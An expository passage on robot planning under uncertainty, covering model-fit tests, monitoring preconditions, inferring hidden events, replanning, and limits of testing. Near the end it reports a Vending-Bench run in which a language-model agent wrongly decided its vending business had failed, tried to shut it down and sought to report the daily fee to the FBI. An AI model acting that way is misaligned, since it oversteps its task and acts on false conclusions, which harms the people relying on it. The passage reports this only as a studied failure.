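The modeller can calculate this number before seeing any data. By the central limit theorem, the average of n independent scores varies around its expected value roughly like a normal distribution. Its standard deviation is about S/√n, where S is the standard deviation of the scores in the record. With Ȳ for the observed average, Laskey's test statistic is

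W = (Ȳ − μ) / (S/√n)

If the model is correct and the record is long, W falls outside the range from −2 to 2 only about 5% of the time.

Unlike Bayes' rule, the test doesn't need a rival model. A robot whose small world leaves out the cracked joint can still notice that its predictions are worse than they should be.

The valve robot can check whether its readings agree, even though it doesn't know which are right. It can compare them in separate pairs, the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. Under the model, 25.5% of pairs should disagree, so 20 pairs should produce 5.1 disagreements on average, with a standard deviation of 1.95. Ten disagreements would be 2.5 standard deviations above that average, and a correct model would produce 10 or more only 1.6% of the time.

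Laskey's formula leads to much the same conclusion. The average score is −0.83 instead of the expected −0.57, and W is −2.1. W is a little closer to zero than −2.5 because S comes from the record itself, which varies more than a correct model would predict.

An alarm like this doesn't identify the cause. A cracked joint that makes the readings random would produce 10 disagreements in 20 pairs on average, and a sensor with 65% accuracy would produce 9.1. Some faults, such as a crack right beside A, may not change the disagreement rate.

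The robot also rarely collects 20 pairs in one job. The lead-of-two plan ends at the first pair that agrees, so a job has 1.3 pairs on average if the model is correct, and 2 if the readings are random. Pooling the records of about 15 jobs would give 20 pairs. Pooling helps detect a bad sensor, because the robot takes the same sensor to every job, but if the problem is a crack in a single machine, the robot collects only a couple of pairs before it closes a valve. Even with 20 pairs of random readings, an alarm set at 10 disagreements goes off only 59% of the time. With 40 pairs and an alarm set at 16, it goes off 92% of the time.

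### Finding a missing link

Laskey's basic test can miss a dependency between variables, particularly if the modeller estimated the probabilities from data. Suppose technicians take 200 pairs of readings on a valve they know is leaking. Each reading is wrong 15% of the time, and the model treats the errors as independent. The score for a pair is the sum of two logarithms, one for each reading, so the average score depends only on how often each reading is wrong. The model's error rates are correct, so the average matches the predicted −0.85 even if a smear on the lens makes the errors occur together.

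To find such a link, Laskey repeats the test on only the cases where one variable has a particular value. Here, those could be the pairs with a wrong first reading, which should be about 30 of the 200. In those pairs, the model predicts that the second reading will be wrong 15% of the time and will score −0.42 on average. If the smear makes half of all second readings repeat the first, the second reading is wrong in 57.5% of those pairs, its average score falls to −1.16, and W is about −4.7. This gives the modeller a reason to link the first reading to another variable, most obviously the second reading.

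Counting disagreements would also reveal the smear, but only if someone thought to do it, whereas Laskey's method checks every variable in turn. However, 40 tests at the 5% level will produce two false alarms on average, even if the model is perfect. Laskey therefore treats the results as hints about where to look for a better model, or as a reason to call in a human operator. The thresholds are even rougher if the robot observes different variables in different jobs, because W then no longer has a known distribution. Laskey derived these tests mathematically and didn't report any trials of them.

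### Deciding what to watch

The valve robot gets evidence about the sensor from readings it already takes. Other checks take extra time or money. A driver could ask about traffic on a distant road every few minutes, or not ask and discover a jam only on reaching it. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (Boutilier, 2000) treats each such check as a decision and accounts for the time or money it takes.

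Suppose there is a probability f that a later step's precondition has failed. If the robot finds out in time, it can switch to an alternative plan. Otherwise it attempts the step and has to recover from the failure. A perfectly reliable check is therefore worth

f × [value of the alternative − value after running into the failure]

In one of Boutilier's test problems, a three-step plan is worth 20 if all goes well. Abandoning it before the first step leaves an alternative worth 12, but abandoning it before the third leaves one worth only 4. Attempting the third step after its precondition has failed leaves 2. Checking that precondition reduces the plan's value by 0.7. If the check were perfect, finding a failure before the first step would raise the value from 2 to 12, so the check would be worthwhile if the probability of failure, f, was above 7%. Just before the third step, finding a failure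 would raise the value only from 2 to 4, so f would have to be above 35%.

Finding a failure early is more valuable than finding it late, but an early check can't detect a failure that happens afterward. It may also find a problem that later goes away, such as a traffic jam that clears before the driver reaches it. In Boutilier's problems, the reports can also be wrong. Whether to check now therefore depends on whether the agent will check again, which makes monitoring itself a POMDP.

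That POMDP is very hard to solve exactly. With n preconditions, there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, and 2ⁿ sets of checks to choose from at the start. Solving the three-step problem exactly took 2.7 hours. Boutilier's shortcut, which took six seconds, is to solve a small problem for each precondition, as if nothing else could fail, and combine the answers during execution. Over 1,331 different beliefs about the preconditions, the result was within 5% of the best value on average, and 17% below it in the worst case. When every precondition was at least 90% likely to hold, all the decisions were optimal.

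The shortcut also handled a 400-step plan in about four hours. Nobody could compute the best policy for that plan, so only the three-step problem shows how much worse the shortcut's policy is than the best one.

The simplest version of the method abandons the plan only if a single precondition gives a reason to, so many small doubts can add up unnoticed. If ten independent preconditions each have a 95% chance of holding, all ten hold only 60% of the time. Boutilier's refined version works backward from the last step and assigns a lower value to continuing because later preconditions may fail. In a five-step problem, this improved decisions by nearly 11% on average when each precondition had a probability of around 0.8 to 0.9. Both versions assume that preconditions fail independently, so during a storm they would underestimate how much checking one road reveals about another.

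A robot that finds a conflict in its plan can decide whether to replan based on how likely a constraint is to be violated during execution (Hiatt and Simmons, 2007, *Towards probabilistic plan management*). For example, a schedule with two overlapping tasks may not need repair if the first usually finishes early. In Hiatt and Simmons's simulations, this approach greatly reduced the total time spent replanning.

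### Inferring events that nobody saw

In May 2005, NASA's Opportunity rover was crossing a dune on Mars when its operators noticed it was moving less than expected. They couldn't see the ground around it clearly, but they concluded it was stuck in loose soil and worked out a way to free it. A new plan that repeated the drive command would not have addressed the likely cause.

Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk (2012), in *DISCOVERHISTORY*, automated this kind of inference. Their program keeps an explanation of the past, an ordered list of its observations, its actions and the events that it thinks occurred in between. Suppose a rover tries to drive east but observes that it hasn't moved. The explanation predicted a "rover moves" event, so it now contradicts the observation. The program can resolve a contradiction in three ways:

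- add an event that would account for the change;
- remove an event it had predicted, and work out which of the event's preconditions must have been false;
- assume that some hidden fact was different from the start.

In the rover example, the program removes the "rover moves" event. That event has the precondition that there is no pit at the rover's location, so the program assumes that a hidden pit was there all along. This resolves the contradiction, and the rover can plan to dig itself out. If several explanations are possible, the program prefers those that need the fewest changes.

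Molineaux and colleagues tested this agent against a version that also replanned after surprises but didn't try to explain them. In one set of 25 random problems, three rovers crossed a 6×6 grid with hidden sand, wind and pits. In another, three satellites had to photograph eight targets despite hidden faults and exploding stars. The agent that looked for explanations reached 78.7% of its goals in the rover problems, compared with 65.3% for the other version, and 76.0% compared with 52.5% in the satellite problems. When the researchers raised the chance of each hidden difficulty in the rover problems from 10% to 30%, both agents did worse, but the one that looked for explanations reached 1.5 times as many goals as the other.

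They built both sets of problems around hidden events, which favours an agent that can infer them. They didn't compare this agent with other planners because they knew of none that could represent these problems. Comparing the two agents does isolate the benefit of explaining surprises, since they were otherwise the same.

Choosing the explanation with the fewest changes can also be a mistake. A single event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is a shorter explanation than two independent events with a probability of 1 in 10 each, but the pair is ten times as likely. A planner with a full probability model would compare these probabilities. DISCOVERHISTORY can only use types of event that somebody has already described. For example, it can discover that a particular square has a pit only if its model already includes pits.

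### Preparing in advance or replanning on demand

Once the robot knows that its plan no longer fits the situation, it needs a new one. A contingency plan specifies in advance what to do after each possible observation. A replanner works out a single course of action, follows it until something unexpected happens, and then plans again from there. In a ten-step job, a replanner makes at most ten plans and spends no time on situations that never arise.

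Replanning worked surprisingly well. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that ignored almost everything about probability and won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004. The program removed chance from the problem and passed the result to FF, a fast planner for deterministic problems. It followed FF's plan until it reached an unexpected state, then called FF again from there.

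The winning version removed chance by keeping only the most probable outcome of each action. A later version treats each possible outcome as a separate action, as if the planner could choose which outcome occurs. In a travel problem from 2004, finishing a trip requires repeating an action that rarely works until it succeeds. The most probable outcome of that action is that nothing happens, so the winning version found no plan that reached the goal and failed in all 30 trials. The later version planned as if the action would succeed, tried again after each failure, and reached the goal in all 30.

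Yoon and colleagues also ran the later version on the problems from the 2006 competition, which it hadn't entered. It had the highest success rate in five of the nine groups of problems and the second highest in the other four. In one group it succeeded in every trial, compared with 27% for the official winner.

These results depended on which problems were used. In most of them a mistake only wasted time, as when a robot dropped a block and could pick it up again. In a 2004 driving problem, the car could get a flat tyre, and only one of the two routes had spares. Both versions of FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 of 30 trials, while another program succeeded in all 30. Yoon and colleagues concluded that the competitions hadn't tested the full difficulty of planning with probabilities, and suggested using a replanner to help find problems on which replanning fails.

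*Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (Little and Thiébaux, 2007) examined what such problems have in common. The blogger treszkai (2018) discusses its example of a climber who has to get down from a roof after his ladder has fallen. He can call for help, and someone will put the ladder back, or he can climb down without it and run a 40% risk of a fatal fall. Climbing down takes fewer steps, and either version of FF-Replan can plan as if he will land safely. A replanner that prefers the shorter plan will therefore have him climb down, and replanning can't help if the fall kills him.

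The valve robot also can't replan after closing the wrong valve, because closing a valve ends its job. Replanning works worst when a mistake is permanent and another choice would have avoided it.

Sometimes every route carries a risk of permanent failure. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, note that unavoidable dead ends are common when actions can fail or resources are limited. The planner can then look for the policy most likely to reach the goal. That policy would have the climber call for help, but finding it requires the probabilities that FF-Replan discards.

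Looking ahead a little can also help. Yoon and colleagues built a prototype that simulates each available action several times, following FF-Replan after that action, and then chooses the action with the best average result. It did much better than FF-Replan alone on a problem with blocks that can explode.

### Replanning with hidden facts

If part of the state is hidden, a replanner has to predict its observations as well as the effects of its actions. In *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*, Brafman and Shani present a planner called SDR, for "sample, determinize, replan". SDR picks one of the states the world might be in and assumes that every observation will be what that state would produce. It still has to gather enough evidence to be sure of reaching the goal, so it doesn't simply plan as if it knew the state. When an observation contradicts the assumed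 state, SDR rules that state out, picks another and replans.

SDR keeps the planning problem small by usually considering only a few of the possible states. Its main rival, CLG, tracks all of them. SDR solved the two largest versions of a problem where the agent has to find unlocked doors in a series of walls, and CLG failed on both. CLG often found shorter plans when it could finish. In the largest search for a file in a tree of folders, CLG averaged 91 actions and SDR averaged 196, though SDR needed less than a third of the time.

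Brafman and Shani then changed one rule in a game called Wumpus to see where each planner would fail. The agent crosses a grid with hidden monsters, which it can smell from neighbouring squares. In the standard game, it can enter only squares it knows are safe.

| What happens at an unsafe square | SDR | CLG |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't enter | Solves a 20×20 grid in 80 actions | Solves it in 155 actions |
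| The agent enters and dies | Fails on every grid | Solves a 16×16 grid in 120 actions |
| The agent enters and runs back to the start | Solves a 16×16 grid in 67 actions | Fails on every grid |

In the standard game, SDR checks before each move that the square is safe in all the possible states. Without the rule that requires this check, SDR follows a plan that is safe in the state it has guessed, so the agent moves without smelling for monsters and eventually dies. CLG detects that the agent would be dead in some of the possible states and avoids the move.

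In the version with restarts, CLG ran out of time. SDR reached the goal, but it always walked into a doubtful square and risked a restart, even far from the beginning, where checking first would have been more efficient. Unlike Boutilier's method, neither planner weighs the effort of checking against the consequences of a mistake.

These results suggest that a planner can combine the two approaches by planning contingencies only for problems it couldn't repair later. In *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux list the drawbacks of replanning as processing power, safety, lost opportunities and dead ends, but describe full conditional planning as very difficult. Suppose a spare handle costs 1 to carry, and there is a 10% chance that the robot will need it and lose 20 without it. The spare is worth taking, because it avoids an expected loss of 2. The robot must decide before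 it sets out, because replanning on site can't produce a handle. If the only risk is a blocked corridor with several ways round it, the robot can wait and replan if it finds the corridor blocked.

### Deciding when to think

Replanning takes time, and the robot may run down its battery or drift off course while it plans. In *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) trained a controller that decides at each step whether to let the planner run a little longer or carry out the next action of the best plan so far. The controller can also change a setting that makes the planner faster but less thorough. Their model includes a separate penalty for planning in each state and allows the state to change while the robot plans.

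They tested it on two problems. In one, a vehicle races to either of two finish lines, and an obstacle may block the nearer one. It makes sense to drive toward the nearer line with a simple plan and work out the longer route only if the obstacle is present. In the other problem, a robot crosses a radioactive area and receives a dose whether it is moving or planning.

Budd and colleagues trained the controller on 10,000 random versions of each problem and tested it on 1,000 new ones. They measured excess cost, meaning the cost above that of the best possible policy if thinking were free. The table gives the average excess cost of other methods, with the new controller's set to 1:

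| Method | Racetrack | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Looks only one planning step ahead | 1.37 | 2.4 |
| Does all its planning at the start | 1.30 | 2.9 |

A fixed ratio of planning to acting also did worse on both problems, even with the best ratio chosen in hindsight. In one radiation run, the new controller planned briefly at the start, moved to a place with little radiation, and planned for longer there. It then made only one more planning step on a journey of 80 moves. The method that looked one step ahead could compare the penalty for planning at its current location with the immediate benefit, but it couldn't account for the penalty soon being lower.

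The controller assumes that the planner's model of the environment is correct, so it learns how to ration planning but not how to detect errors in the model. It also needs training problems that resemble the ones it will face. Because the planner chooses the route, the controller can't send the robot somewhere just because it would be a good place to plan.

NASA's Perseverance rover has a simpler replanner. The rover's operators on Earth send it a day's activities in advance and can't intervene quickly if one takes longer or shorter than expected. With a fixed timetable, they would have to allow generous time for each activity, and the rover would often be idle between activities. If they allow 120 minutes for a drive that takes 90, the onboard planner can use the spare 30 minutes to start the next activity early, fit in another one, or let the rover sleep to save energy.

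Wayne Chi, Steve Chien and colleagues described the design in *Embedding a Scheduler in Execution for a Planetary Rover* (2018). The planner places activities in the timetable one at a time, in order of priority, and doesn't move those it has already placed. This method may miss a better timetable, but it is quick enough to repeat on the rover's slow computer when activities finish early or late. The planner uses an estimated duration for each activity and doesn't average over possible outcomes, so the operators have to allow for uncertainty when they set the estimates, priorities and energy limits.

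### Testing before use

A designer can look for many failures before the robot starts work. The first test is to run the policy in a simulator built from the planner's own model. This mainly catches programming mistakes, because the average reward should match the calculated value if the code is correct. For the lead-of-two plan, the average of 1,000 runs should usually be between 6.1 and 6.7.

The next tests change the simulator while leaving the policy alone. Researchers did this for the ACAS X prototype when they tried each logic with pilots it wasn't designed for. The designer should start by removing one simplification at a time, so that she can tell which one caused a drop in performance:

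| Simulator | Close after one reading | Close at a lead of two |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's own model | 4.50 | 6.41 |
| Sensor accuracy of 65% | −1.50 | −0.41 |
| Half of later readings repeat the one before | 4.50 | 4.28 |
| 10% chance of interruption at each later action | 3.95 | 4.52 |
| Repeated readings and interruptions together | 3.95 | 3.12 |

The lead-of-two plan is still better when interruptions are the only problem, but not when readings also repeat. After testing changes one at a time, a designer therefore needs to test some of them together. Seven simplifications make only 21 pairs, so she can usually test every pair. For errors in the observation probabilities alone, she can instead calculate how much error the policy tolerates, as Kraske and colleagues did.

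Tests should also cause failures and interruptions at different moments. If the robot stops after its first reading, it loses 1. If it stops with the handle half turned, it may leave the machine in a worse state than before. If the power fails after the robot closes the valve but before it records this, it may restart with a false belief about its progress. A test that always interrupts between actions would miss the last two cases. The designer should also interrupt the robot while it is recovering from an earlier interruption, and check that it resumes with the right belief.

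The robot's alarms need testing too. The designer can put a cracked joint into the simulator and count how often the robot notices the crack before closing a valve. She should also count false alarms, since a robot that keeps stopping for no reason may be of little use.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the robot completes 300 test runs without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The designer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, n runs without a failure give a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/n. To show in this way that the robot fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, she would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

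This limit applies only to the conditions of the test, and only if the runs are independent. If all 300 runs use the same simulated building, they may reveal little about the next building. The source of the test cases also matters. Suppose a cracked joint is the cause in 2% of real jobs. A random sample of 300 real jobs would have only a 0.2% chance of including no such jobs. But if a simulator generates the jobs from a model with only two valves, none will include a cracked joint, however many runs there are.

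Studies of AI agents often have far fewer runs. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had language models operate a simulated vending machine for many days, starting with $500. Each model had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2, and it learned about sales and deliveries through messages and software tools. Most models did this five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of them, ended with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who did the task once, but it ended its worst run with $476.

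In that run, the model assumed that its goods had arrived because the expected delivery date had come. They hadn't, so its attempt to restock the machine failed. Rather than wait or check the delivery again, it decided that the business had failed, tried to close it, and then treated the continuing daily fee as a crime to report to the FBI. The failed restocking contradicted the model's prediction, but it drew the wrong conclusion and acted on that for the rest of the run. Backlund and Petersson found similar breakdowns in all the models, with no clear relation to when a model's memory filled up.

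These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their profits are a poor guide to what newer agents can do. Five runs are also too few to estimate any agent's breakdown rate precisely. A model that completed all five without a breakdown could still have a true breakdown rate as high as 45%, at the same 95% confidence.
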